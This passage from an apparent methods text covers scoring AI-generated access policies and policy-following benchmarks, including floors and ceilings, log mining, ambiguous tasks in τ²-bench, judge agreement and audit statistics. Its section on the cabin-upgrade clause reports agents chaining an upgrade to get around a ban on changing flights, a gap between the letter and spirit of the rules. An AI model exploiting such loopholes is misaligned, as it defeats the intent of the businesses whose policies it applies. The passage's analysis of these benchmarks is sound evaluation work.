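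In this example, the floors and ceilings match, so the policy has no freedom over downloads or streams. They differ when a list might be incomplete. If the document doesn't specify whether a list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. Suppose the sentence about undescribed requests were missing and the reviewer answered that both lists were open. The floors would stay the same, but the ceilings would then come only from explicit bans. Downloads would have one ceiling, the embargo, and streams would have none.

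| Request | Lists complete | Lists open |
|---|---|---|
| A band member downloads a track that isn't under embargo | Must allow | Must allow |
| The producer downloads an embargoed track | Must deny | Must deny |
| The album's photographer downloads a track that isn't under embargo | Must deny | Either decision passes |
| A fan streams an unreleased track | Must deny | Either decision passes |
| A fan deletes a track | Not checked | Not checked |

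The photographer's request lies between the floor and the ceiling. If the musician wants the photographer to have access, a generator that writes the extra rule no longer loses marks for it, but one that leaves the rule out also passes. With an open list, a policy that exposes the unreleased track can pass too. The words "once it is released" limit only the access that the policy must give fans, so without a ceiling for streaming, a policy that let anyone stream anything would pass.

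The document never mentions deleting a track, and AutoCedar has no floor or ceiling for unmentioned actions. Cedar will deny the request by default, but if the generated policy contains a stray rule that lets fans delete tracks, none of the seven checks will reject it. The document includes a sentence requiring the app to deny whatever it doesn't describe, but AutoCedar applies that sentence only to the actions it has found in the text. The risk is greatest when the application supplies its own list of actions, which may include many that the document doesn't mention. A study could reduce this risk by adding a ceiling that permits nothing for each unmentioned action, once the owner has confirmed that nobody needs that action.

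Sometimes an owner knows that a policy must allow some access but not exactly which requests it should allow. For these cases, *CedarBench*, the benchmark that Vatsa and colleagues built alongside AutoCedar, also has a check that requires a policy to allow at least one request from a given set. The clinic could use it to require that somebody be able to amend a record at night, without naming who.

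In the 50-rule example, the hospital could use its 40 known rules as the floor and its explicit bans as the ceiling. A's eight correct extras would not count against it unless they broke a ban. A's three wrong rules and B's one wrong rule would also fail only if they broke a ban. Checking against the floor would catch the five known rules that B missed but not the ten that the reference omits. A generator that copied the floor exactly would pass every check.

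The two boundaries keep a study from penalizing correct additions, but they can't measure how many intended rules a generator missed if the floor leaves those rules out. They also take more work to write than a single policy, and a mistake in either one can make a correct policy fail, as the 19 faulty AutoCedar targets show. If someone declares an incomplete list complete, the floor and ceiling coincide, and a correct extra rule counts as a false positive again.

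Ceilings are especially easy to get wrong when people write them from single sentences. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied ceilings in the form of lists of requests that a system must always refuse. One author and three language models wrote such lists from the prose of five public policies. They then checked exhaustively for requests that a list would refuse but the policy grants. A clause based on a plain permission is invalid because "nurses may read charts" doesn't imply that nobody else may. But even clauses that accurately copied an explicit restriction, of the form "only X may do Y", often conflicted with the policy, as did 16 of the author's 23 clauses and 63 of the models' 109.

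"Only" usually applies to one section of a document. A section on physiotherapy might say that only physiotherapists may read physiotherapy notes, while another section lets a patient's own doctor read the whole record. In 97% of the 137,454 conflicts, the access came from a rule other than the one the "only" clause was about. If used unchecked, the four lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access that the policies grant. The check treats the formal policies as correct, so it can't detect cases where an owner did mean "only" and the policy was too loose. AutoCedar is less likely to apply "only" too broadly because it builds the ceiling for an action from every way the document allows it.

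### Rules that a log cannot identify

Logs leave out far more than documents do, because they record only what people requested. Xu and Stoller (2014) observe in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that a log of used permissions gives only a lower bound on what people are allowed to do. A method that recovers the policy must therefore be free to grant some permissions that the log doesn't show. Xu and Stoller call these over-assignments.

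To keep these in check, they give each candidate policy a cost to minimise:

cost = size of the policy + wₒ × (over-assignments ÷ number of users) + wᵤ × (share of log entries that the policy would deny)

The last term allows for noise, since some entries may record access that nobody should have had. The user chooses the weights wₒ and wᵤ. Suppose a clinic has 20 users, and a general rule is three units shorter than a specific one but grants ten permissions that the log doesn't show. Choosing the general rule lowers the total by 3 and raises it by wₒ × 10/20, so the general rule scores better if wₒ is less than 6. The log doesn't determine whether wₒ should be 5 or 7, so the chosen weight substitutes for knowledge of what the clinic wants.

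Recorded denials help, but they are not always enough. The logs in *Generation, Not Selection* contained 2,000 permitted and 600 denied requests, and the researchers held back a fifth of them for testing. A language model proposed rules, and a filter threw out any rule that would permit a request the log showed as denied. The resulting policy therefore never permits a request recorded as denied, but the paper acknowledges that the filter guarantees nothing about other requests.

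The looser version of one rule passed the filter in this way. It covered the same 54 permitted requests as the correct version, and the only denied request it would have allowed was among the 120 held back for testing. The paper's main measure of recall still counted all nine rules as recovered in that run, because it requires only that some proposal cover at least 90% of the requests each rule permits, even if that proposal is too loose.

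The clinic could easily have this problem. Suppose physiotherapists may read their patients' records only on weekdays, and none has tried on a weekend. The log then fits both a rule with the weekday condition and a rule without it. If all the physiotherapists in the log happen to work in the same building, a method that keeps whatever the permitted requests have in common may add the building as a condition and make the rule too strict.

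Rarely used rules are the hardest to identify. In the experiment, the researchers made the most common of the nine rules 243 times as likely to be used as the rarest. In one of the two simulated organisations, the rarest rule accounted for only 6 to 12 requests in each log. Exceptions for contractors or temporary staff also tend to be rarely used, and a mistake in one can matter as much as a mistake in a common rule.

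A language model can partly make up for missing evidence by using what names mean. When the researchers replaced names such as "contractor" with meaningless codes, the share of rules that Claude Opus 5 recovered from one log fell from 100% to 33%. On a log from the other organisation, where even the rarest rule had more examples, it stayed at 78%. Each figure comes from a single log, but the contrast suggests that the model was filling gaps with its general knowledge of how organisations work. A model can reasonably use that knowledge to guess at a missing rule, but the guess isn't evidence of what this clinic's owners decided.

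The clinic can settle the matter without the log by asking the head of records whether a physiotherapist may open a patient's record on a Saturday.

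## Scoring cases that the written policy does not settle

The head of records can decide whether a physiotherapist may open a record on a Saturday, but a model that has only the clinic's guidelines can't if they support either answer. The case is then open, and the reference records only one of the defensible readings.

### Open cases and contradictory references

Xiao and Cai describe a case in RuleArena, a benchmark whose airline tasks involve calculating the total cost of a trip under written baggage rules. A first-class passenger checks four bags, two of which travel free, but the rules don't specify which two. A free bag also gets a higher weight limit, so the choice affects the surcharges. The reference program picks the bags that save the most money and arrives at $949. Another choice gives $1,019, which the benchmark marks wrong even though the calculation applies every stated fee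 correctly.

A reference that contradicts its own text is a different fault. In ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, one question asks who, other than a colleague or a union representative, may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. The stored answer includes the colleague and the union representative, which no reading of the question supports.

A researcher can correct the grievance answer and rescore the responses already collected, but the baggage task has no correct answer until somebody decides how to allocate the free bags.

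Even a reference that contradicts the written policy may not be a mistake. *PolicyBank* (2026) takes tasks with such references from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and treats the references as the company's real requirements and the written policy as out of date. A researcher working with a real company could ask it which is right.

A program can find some suspicious cases by looking for identical inputs with opposite labels. In the test set of PolicyGuardBench, where models judge whether a sequence of actions breaks a policy, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of such records, covering 143 of the 11,545 records. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of those 143 wrong. Some of these conflicts may come from careless labelling, or from summaries that dropped a relevant detail, so 61 is not a count of the cases the policy leaves open.

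### An audit of two customer-service policies

Hongliu Cao's *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (September 2026) audits τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In this benchmark, AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, using a written policy and tools that change bookings or orders. Each task stores one correct course of action.

Before looking at any agent's work, Cao went through both policies clause by clause, with help from AI tools, and applied four tests:

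- **Scope:** does the clause cover this situation?
- **Boundary:** does it deal with edge cases?
- **Composition:** is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- **Assumption:** does it depend on something that nobody wrote down?

This reading found 17 ambiguities, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao's classification has five kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | Example | Number found |
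|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | May an agent cancel and rebook a ticket that the policy forbids changing? | 4 |
| A clause covers the topic but not an edge case | Must a customer give a payment method when the price difference is zero? | 6 |
| Two clear clauses conflict | None | 0 |
| A rule depends on an undefined idea | When do "the last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
| Clear rules may or may not combine | May a customer upgrade a ticket and then use the better ticket's rights? | 3 |

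The one candidate for conflicting clauses involved a task whose reference was wrong on any reading, so Cao excluded it.

Cao then examined tasks that agents had failed. Cao counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a specific clause, the clause was ambiguous or did not address the point, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 had each attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Seven airline tasks and no retail tasks were affected. The table gives each model's successes in four attempts.

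| Task | Disputed question | Reference answer | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Can a customer get compensation for a delay without changing or cancelling? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 | The same | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Should the agent compensate a business passenger who hasn't asked to change or cancel? | No | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | May the agent cancel and rebook to get around a ban on changes? | No, pass the customer to a person | 2 | 4 | 3 |
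| 29 | The same | Change the booking directly | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | May the customer upgrade and then change flights? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | The same | No | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Success on these seven** | | | **32.1%** | **42.9%** | **35.7%** |
| **Success on the other 43** | | | **64.5%** | **48.3%** | **40.7%** |

GPT-5 therefore did 32.4 points worse on the affected tasks, while Kimi did 5.4 points worse and Mistral 5.0.

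The compensation tasks depend on how one phrase in the policy is interpreted. An agent may offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 treated this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, but the reference includes a certificate without either. In one run of Task 27, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the same amount as in the reference. The run still scored zero because the flights are unchanged in the reference.

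### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

The retail policy has gaps too. Agents may use the tool that modifies an order only "once per order", and it isn't clear whether a failed attempt counts. The policy also doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel or return an order after modifying it. The tools settle both questions in practice, because a modification moves the order out of "pending" status and the tools then block further changes.

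Airline bookings keep their status after a change, so an agent can upgrade a ticket and then move the flight. The airline policy includes a warning that the tools don't check whether a customer is eligible for cancellation or compensation. Cao counted 32 policy checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools.

Cao's explanation is that an ambiguity affects scores only when the tools let agents act on it. This is plausible, but the airline policy is also much more complicated than the retail one, and Cao acknowledges that two policies aren't enough to separate the effects. Generated access policies are closer to the airline case because the policy itself usually determines who gets access, so there may be no further check to keep a disagreement about its meaning from affecting scores.

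### The cabin-upgrade clause

Tasks 32 and 45 depend on two sentences in the airline policy. One is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The other is "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." A customer with a basic economy ticket could therefore upgrade to economy and then ask to change flights. Each step is allowed on its own, but the policy doesn't specify whether the original restriction still applies after the upgrade.

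In Task 32, a customer wants a nonstop flight and is willing to upgrade. The reference response is to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights. All three models noticed this route, but Kimi concluded that the restriction on changing flights still applied. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants to move a flight, and the reference response is to refuse. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route once and lost marks for it.

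Anthropic found the same ambiguity in 2025 when testing Claude Opus 4.5, and its two accounts of the behaviour differ. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The model's system card, a longer technical report, called the behaviour a gap between the letter and spirit of the instructions and advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

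Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, later revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, many of the fixes came from an Amazon audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. None of the fixes changed the policy. In the revised Task 32, the customer explicitly asks to upgrade and then change flights, and the agent should do both. In the revised Task 45, the customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, so the agent should leave the flights unchanged.

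The revised tasks require opposite outcomes, which Cao describes as opposite answers to the same question, but they don't strictly contradict each other. If upgrading lifts the restriction, the first customer can change flights and the second can't, because the second won't upgrade. The revision avoids the question of whether upgrading lifts the restriction in Task 45, but it will come up again in any task where the customer would accept an upgrade if the agent suggested it.

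Cao proposes adding a sentence to the policy telling agents not to suggest the upgrade route unless the customer asks for it. This gives the expected outcome in both revised tasks. Anthropic instead tried stating that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a modification, and found that Claude stopped using the loopholes. Under that wording, the reference for Task 32 would be wrong. Both clarifications are reasonable, and choosing between them is a business decision that close reading of the policy cannot settle.

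### Ambiguity or difficulty

Cao argues that ambiguity, and not just greater difficulty, lowered the scores on the seven tasks. The main argument is that GPT-5's score fell the most, although it was the best model on the other tasks. If the tasks were just harder, a stronger model's score should have fallen less.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 also had the highest success rate on the other tasks, so its rate had the most room to drop. All three models succeeded on roughly a third to two-fifths of the affected runs, and GPT-5 was only three successes behind Kimi. The sample is also only seven tasks. If we treat them as a random sample of such tasks, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's success rate runs from about zero to 67%, which includes its 64.5% success rate on the other tasks. Cao computed intervals by resampling individual runs, which treats four attempts at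 the same task as independent and makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

The way tasks were selected also exaggerates the gap. Cao could confirm that a task was affected only if at least one run had failed, so tasks that every model always passed ended up in the comparison group. This also affects Cao's finding that a model's results varied about 1.6 times as much between attempts at an affected task, because a task that every run passes has no variation.

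Some failures were unrelated to ambiguity in the policy. Seven of Kimi's 16 failures on the affected tasks ended in tool errors or missing data. Mistral twice accepted a customer's false claim to have gold membership, and three times broke a restriction it had just stated correctly.

Much of the effect comes from the compensation clause. Without Tasks 2 and 27, Kimi succeeded on 60% of the affected runs and Mistral on 45%, each higher than its rate on the unaffected tasks. GPT-5 interpreted the clause strictly and failed all eight of its runs on those two tasks. If the grader had accepted that interpretation, GPT-5 could have succeeded on up to 17 of 28 runs (60.7%), which nearly closes its gap. This supports Cao's view that GPT-5 could do the tasks and lost marks for its interpretation.

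But Sierra's revision also adopted the strict answer for those two tasks and classified the old references as incorrect, so the tasks may have had faulty references rather than being open cases. Cao replies that the original annotator and the maintainers would be unlikely to disagree about a clear clause. Task 29 is doubtful as well. The policy forbids changing a booking's destination, yet the original reference moved a passenger from one New York airport to another. That is defensible only if the two airports count as the same destination. The revision replaced the change with cancelling and rebooking.

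The transcripts are better evidence than the averages. In one run of Task 29, GPT-5 told the customer that the policy ruled out cancelling, and in another it said that the policy ruled out only cancelling with a refund. Anthropic's rewording is also strong evidence, since changing the text alone changed the behaviour. To find out how much ambiguity lowers scores, someone could rewrite each disputed clause once for each reading, adjust the references to match, and rerun the same tasks.

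### Evaluators who read the same rules differently

Cases that the policy leaves open also affect studies that use a judge instead of a stored answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full Model Spec, a request and an OpenAI model's response, and judged whether the response complied.

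Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

These figures are hard to interpret alone because evaluators who flag responses at random will also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

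Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 72.3% of responses on average. The evaluators flagged 40% of responses on average, so two evaluators flagging at random at that rate would both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of responses and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, agreeing on 52% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.723 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, which matches the published value and means the evaluators achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

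For comparison, three people who labelled the actions of computer-using agents in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) agreed with a kappa of 0.84. The tasks are too different to conclude that people are better judges than models.

Kappa is especially useful for access policies, where most decisions are denials. If two reviewers agree on 90% of the clinic's requests and each permits 10%, chance alone would give 82% agreement. Their kappa is only 0.44, about the same as for the Model Spec evaluators.

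Claude's greater strictness explains only some of the disagreements. Based on the published rates, Claude flagged about 23% of the responses that o3 passed, and o3 flagged about 10% of those that Claude passed. In one example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual, while o3 judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false. In another, o3 objected that an explanation of loan assessment lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as educational.

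A disagreement lowers kappa whether the policy leaves the case open or an evaluator made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation. They also chose requests that create conflicts, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared an automated grader with human judgments on 2,586 criteria. The two disagreed on 65 criteria, and 62 of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the agent had done. Better evidence about the agent's behaviour wouldn't resolve those 62 disagreements.

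A majority vote produces a verdict but doesn't settle the question, and the result can depend heavily on the voting rule. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of evaluators flagged all five models' responses 9.7% of the time. When one evaluator's objection was enough to flag a response, the figure rose to 49.4%.

### Four remedies

A researcher who finds cases that the policy does not settle can clarify the policy, accept several answers, report those cases separately, or exclude them. This choice affects what a high score means.

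| Remedy | What it requires | What a high score then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the policy | A decision from the owner and new runs | The model follows the clarified text |
| Accept several answers | A list of defensible readings | The model follows a defensible reading |
| Report separately | A list of open cases | The model does well where the text is clear, with a second figure for how often it matches the chosen reading elsewhere |
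| Exclude | A list of open cases | The model does well where the text is clear |

Clarifying the policy is the best option when its owner is available, because it also improves the policy that people will use. But it changes the task. Xiao and Cai point out that adding a cost-minimising rule to the baggage task changes what the model is asked to do, so researchers must collect new responses instead of rescoring the old ones. The new score also doesn't show how well the model handles the vague documents that most organisations have.

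Accepting several answers avoids penalising a model for failing to guess the annotator's preference. How this is done matters, because one reading can determine many decisions. Suppose a clinic's guidelines let staff read a record "within 24 hours of a visit" without specifying whether the time runs from the patient's arrival or departure. Of 1,000 requests, 20 fall between the two deadlines, ten from doctors and ten from nurses. The reference policy counts from arrival, so it denies all 20. The table assumes the policies agree on all other requests.

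| Generated policy | Score against one reference | Score if either decision passes on each request | Score against the closer complete reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from arrival | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counts from departure | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Counts from departure for doctors and from arrival for nurses | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The guidelines do not support the third policy, but it gets full marks if each request is scored separately, as it would be with a floor and a ceiling. Comparing the generated policy with each complete reading of the guidelines catches the inconsistency. The number of complete readings grows quickly, since five independent ambiguities with two interpretations each produce 32 possible policies, but a solver can check them one by one.

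Somebody still has to list the defensible readings, and the list may not include the one the model chose. Asking a model to generate the alternatives doesn't reliably solve this. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that in the CLEVER audit, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 matched the reference. A list that is too broad gives credit for readings the owner would reject. Even with a good list, a policy can get full marks and still not be the one the clinic wants.

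A study could also accept a question as an answer. A system that asks which of the two meanings of "within 24 hours" applies may be more useful to the clinic than one that guesses correctly. The benchmark ShARC lets models ask for clarification, but Xiao and Cai found two records in it that have identical inputs and different reference answers. One is "No" and the other is a clarifying question. ShARC's developers would have to decide when asking is right.

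Reporting open cases separately keeps the most information. Cao recommends it, and it lets readers see that GPT-5 scored 64.5% on 43 tasks and 32.1% on the seven open ones. The second figure measures how often GPT-5 matched the annotator's choices and is too imprecise to rank models. Reporting whether each model interprets a clause the same way every time would also help, since an organisation can correct a consistent misreading more easily than an erratic one.

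Excluding open cases gives a single, cleaner score but can change how models compare. Without the seven open tasks, GPT-5's overall success rate rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, while Kimi's rises by less than a point, so GPT-5's lead grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Xiao and Cai therefore recommend that researchers report both the original number of cases and the number that remain.

Exclusions can remove a large part of a benchmark. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The 24 removed tasks include both ambiguous tasks and tasks whose answers contradict the policy, so their total doesn't show how common either fault is. Princeton HAL also keeps a page for the full version, with a warning about those 24 tasks.

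Researchers should use the policy to choose which tasks to exclude before they see any results, as Cao did in the first stage of the audit. Checking only the tasks that a model failed would favour that model, just as adjudicating only disagreements does. Cao's list of seven depended partly on failures, so even 64.5% may slightly overestimate GPT-5's success on tasks where the policy is clear.

The clinic can exclude open cases from a study, but its record system still has to permit or deny every request it receives. If nobody decides what "within 24 hours" means, the system will apply whichever interpretation the generated policy contains.

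## Correcting the score and wording the conclusion

Setting open cases aside gives a study a cleaner score, but any remaining errors in the reference still affect it. A researcher can correct the score by checking two random samples, one of policies that match the reference and one of policies that don't. Reviewing only the disagreements would make the score too high.

### Sampling both groups

Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, each with its own reference policy. A model's policy is equivalent to the reference on 280 tasks and differs on the other 120, so the study reports a score of 70%. An auditor who can consult the policies' owners then takes 60 randomly chosen tasks from each group and checks whether the model's policy does what the owners want.

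| Group | Tasks | Audited | Model's policy is right | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 280 | 60 | 57 (95%) | 266 |
| Differs from the reference | 120 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 48 |
| All tasks | 400 | 120 | | 314 (78.5%) |

The model's policies are therefore right on an estimated 78.5% of tasks. If the auditor had checked only the disagreements, the researcher would have added 48 tasks to the 280 matches and reported 82%. The 3.5-point gap comes from the estimated 14 matches on which both policies are wrong.

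The corrected score should weight each group by its share of the benchmark. Pooling the audited tasks gives 81 right out of 120, or 67.5%, which is too low because disagreements make up half of the audit but only 30% of the benchmark.

The audit also measures how often the reference is wrong. A reference is wrong if it matches an incorrect model policy, or if it differs from a correct one on a task with only one acceptable answer. An estimated 62 of the 400 references (15.5%) are therefore wrong, plus any on tasks where the model's policy and the reference are wrong in different ways.

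*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 12,726 automatically labelled product descriptions. Each label states whether the text supports a claim about the product, such as its colour. A panel of language models voted on every label, and experts reviewed the 1,416 labels that the vote contradicted. If all the other labels were right, the original labels were 92.6% accurate. An expert then checked 400 of the 11,310 labels that the vote had supported, and overturned 12. Allowing for errors of this kind lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

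*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) traces its version of this kind of estimator to work by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934.

The audited tasks have to be chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the checked cases establish otherwise. In the example, the auditor found 81 policies that are right and 39 that are wrong. Without random selection, the other 280 could all be wrong or all be right, so the true score could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Random selection makes the unchecked tasks likely to resemble the checked ones. An auditor who picks tasks that look suspicious will find more faults, but can't use these weights.

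It also helps if the auditor doesn't know which group a policy came from. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a reviewer checked 1,000 of the 19,405 publications that an AI system had classified. The reviewer saw the source text but not the system's labels or reasons.

### The standard error and interval

A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. To calculate how different, write W for a group's share of all tasks and p for the share of its audited policies that are right. The estimate is W₁p₁ + W₂p₂. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and multiplying p by W multiplies its variance by W². With N tasks in a group and n of them audited, this gives:

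variance = sum over both groups of W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

The factor 1 − n/N accounts for how much of the group the auditor has checked. It falls to zero if the auditor checks every task, because nothing is then left to chance. Choi and colleagues use the same formula, with groups based on how confident a model is in its answers. In the example:

- Matches: 0.7² × (1 − 60/280) × (0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 59 = 0.000310
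- Disagreements: 0.3² × (1 − 60/120) × (0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 59 = 0.000183

The total is 0.000493. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0222, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 74.1% to 82.9%.

The reported 70% is well outside this interval. The 82% figure is just inside it, but only because the audit is small. A larger audit would narrow the interval around the true value, but the method that gives 82% would still count every match as right.

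This interval applies to the 400 tasks in the benchmark. If they were a random sample from a larger collection of tasks, the interval for the whole collection would be wider, at about 73% to 84%. Few benchmarks are random samples, so even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about policies in general.

Splitting the audit equally works well here because it is close to the most precise split, which gives each group a number of checks proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). That value is 0.153 for the matches and 0.147 for the disagreements, which works out to about 61 and 59 checks. There are more matches, but nearly all of them are right, so each check adds less information. An equal split can also be a poor choice. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, where the group sizes were very uneven, 200 checks gave a typical error of 4.6 points when split equally and 2.5 when split in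 proportion to group size.

Each model needs its own audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an automated judge's error rates can depend on the agent it is judging, so a researcher can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. The same limitation applies to the 95% and 40% in the example, because a second model that repeats more of the reference's mistakes would have more wrong policies among its matches.

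### When an audit finds no errors

If a check of 60 randomly chosen references finds nothing wrong, up to about 5% of all the references could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a share p of the references is faulty, the chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 4.6% for p = 5%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of references checked.

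| References checked, none faulty | Highest defect rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the reference set is much larger than the sample. For a set of 400 references, the limit after 60 clean checks is slightly lower, at 18 faulty references, or 4.5%.

Scarinci and colleagues' audit included 100 labels on which the whole panel had agreed, and the expert overturned none. That is good evidence, but it still allows an error rate of up to 3%. Unanimous votes covered about 36% of the products, so more than 100 of those products could still have wrong labels.

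If all 60 audited matches had been right, the variance formula would fail, because p(1 − p) would be zero, implying that the share of correct matches was known exactly. The researcher should then use the 5% limit for that group instead, which allows the overall score to be about 3.4 points lower. Even with three errors, the formula is only approximate. An exact calculation puts the error rate among the matches between 1.0% and 13.9%.

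Measuring a defect rate precisely takes many more checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits an image data set in which 8.09% of the labels are wrong. Its two methods typically needed about 1,400 and 1,500 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. Both use confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid even if the researcher looks at the results repeatedly and stops the audit at any point. A conventional sample with its size fixed in advance would need only about 700 checks, but the researcher would have to complete them all, even if the early results looked good.

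### When the auditor makes mistakes

Suppose now that the auditor makes mistakes, rejecting 5% of correct policies and accepting 5% of wrong ones. If the true share of correct policies is θ, the auditor will accept a share of 0.95θ + 0.05(1 − θ). Setting this equal to the observed 78.5% gives θ = 81.7%. The same calculation for the matches gives 100%, so the three policies the auditor rejected there could all be correct.

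The correction also works when a language model is the auditor, but people must first check enough of its verdicts to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of one another's multiple-choice answers. On one benchmark, only six of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human checks than an ordinary random audit, even under favourable assumptions, and on a second benchmark none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many human checks as auditing the answers directly. Like a policy that permits everything, a judge that accepts nearly every answer looks accurate when most answers are right.

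Sometimes nobody can give a final verdict, for example because the clinic's owners are unavailable or two heads of department disagree. Walter and Irwig, reviewing the equivalent problem in medicine, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates calculated for everyone else.

### Latent class models

A latent class model treats the right answer as unknown. It uses the pattern of agreement among several imperfect sources to estimate how often each one is wrong and how common each answer is.

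The data must contain at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two medical tests on one population give four combinations of results. The shares of these combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of people who have the disease.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying the same two tests to two populations with different disease rates. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own disease rate, so there are six numbers and six unknowns. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

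| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Treating the Mantoux test as perfect in the school district would suggest that the Tine test misses four of 18 cases, or 22%. Hui and Walter's model instead estimates that the Tine test misses 3.1% of cases and the Mantoux test 3.4%, with disease rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated miss rates are close to those in a study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, where the Tine test missed 3.3% and the Mantoux test 3.0%.

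The clinic could do something similar with two sources, the generated policy and the reference, in two departments that differ in how much access they should allow. Each source would need to have the same error rates in both departments. With three sources, one department is enough, because the data provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The researcher must also assume that each source is better than chance. Otherwise, a solution with every answer reversed fits the data equally well.

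The most demanding assumption is conditional independence, which means that among requests with the same right answer, the sources make their errors independently. The calculation of the clinic's score also used this assumption. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A model and an administrator who both work from the clinic's guidelines are more like two doctors reading the same X-ray, and may make the same errors.

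Shared errors can make the model's results completely wrong. In the earlier case, the generated policy and the reference both lack the rule for covering staff, and their only errors are the same five wrong denials. Suppose a third author, who has talked to the ward staff, writes a policy that includes the rule but wrongly denies ten other requests.

| Generated policy | Reference | Third policy | Requests |
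|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | 85 |
| Permit | Permit | Deny | 10 |
| Deny | Deny | Permit | 5 |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | 900 |

A latent class model that assumes independence will estimate that the first two policies are perfect, because independent sources with errors would sometimes differ. It will also classify five of the third author's permits as errors. Those five requests came from the covering staff, and only the third author got them right. The model fits the counts exactly, so the researcher can't detect the mistake from the data.

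Subtil and colleagues calculate the effect in less extreme cases and find that ignoring tests' tendency to make the same mistakes generally overstates a test's sensitivity and specificity. More complicated models allow for shared errors, but *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* cites studies in which models with different assumptions about those errors all fit the data well but gave different estimates. The choice of model therefore has to be based on knowledge of how the sources work.

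Adding more language models as sources doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The amount of independent information in such a panel is roughly:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

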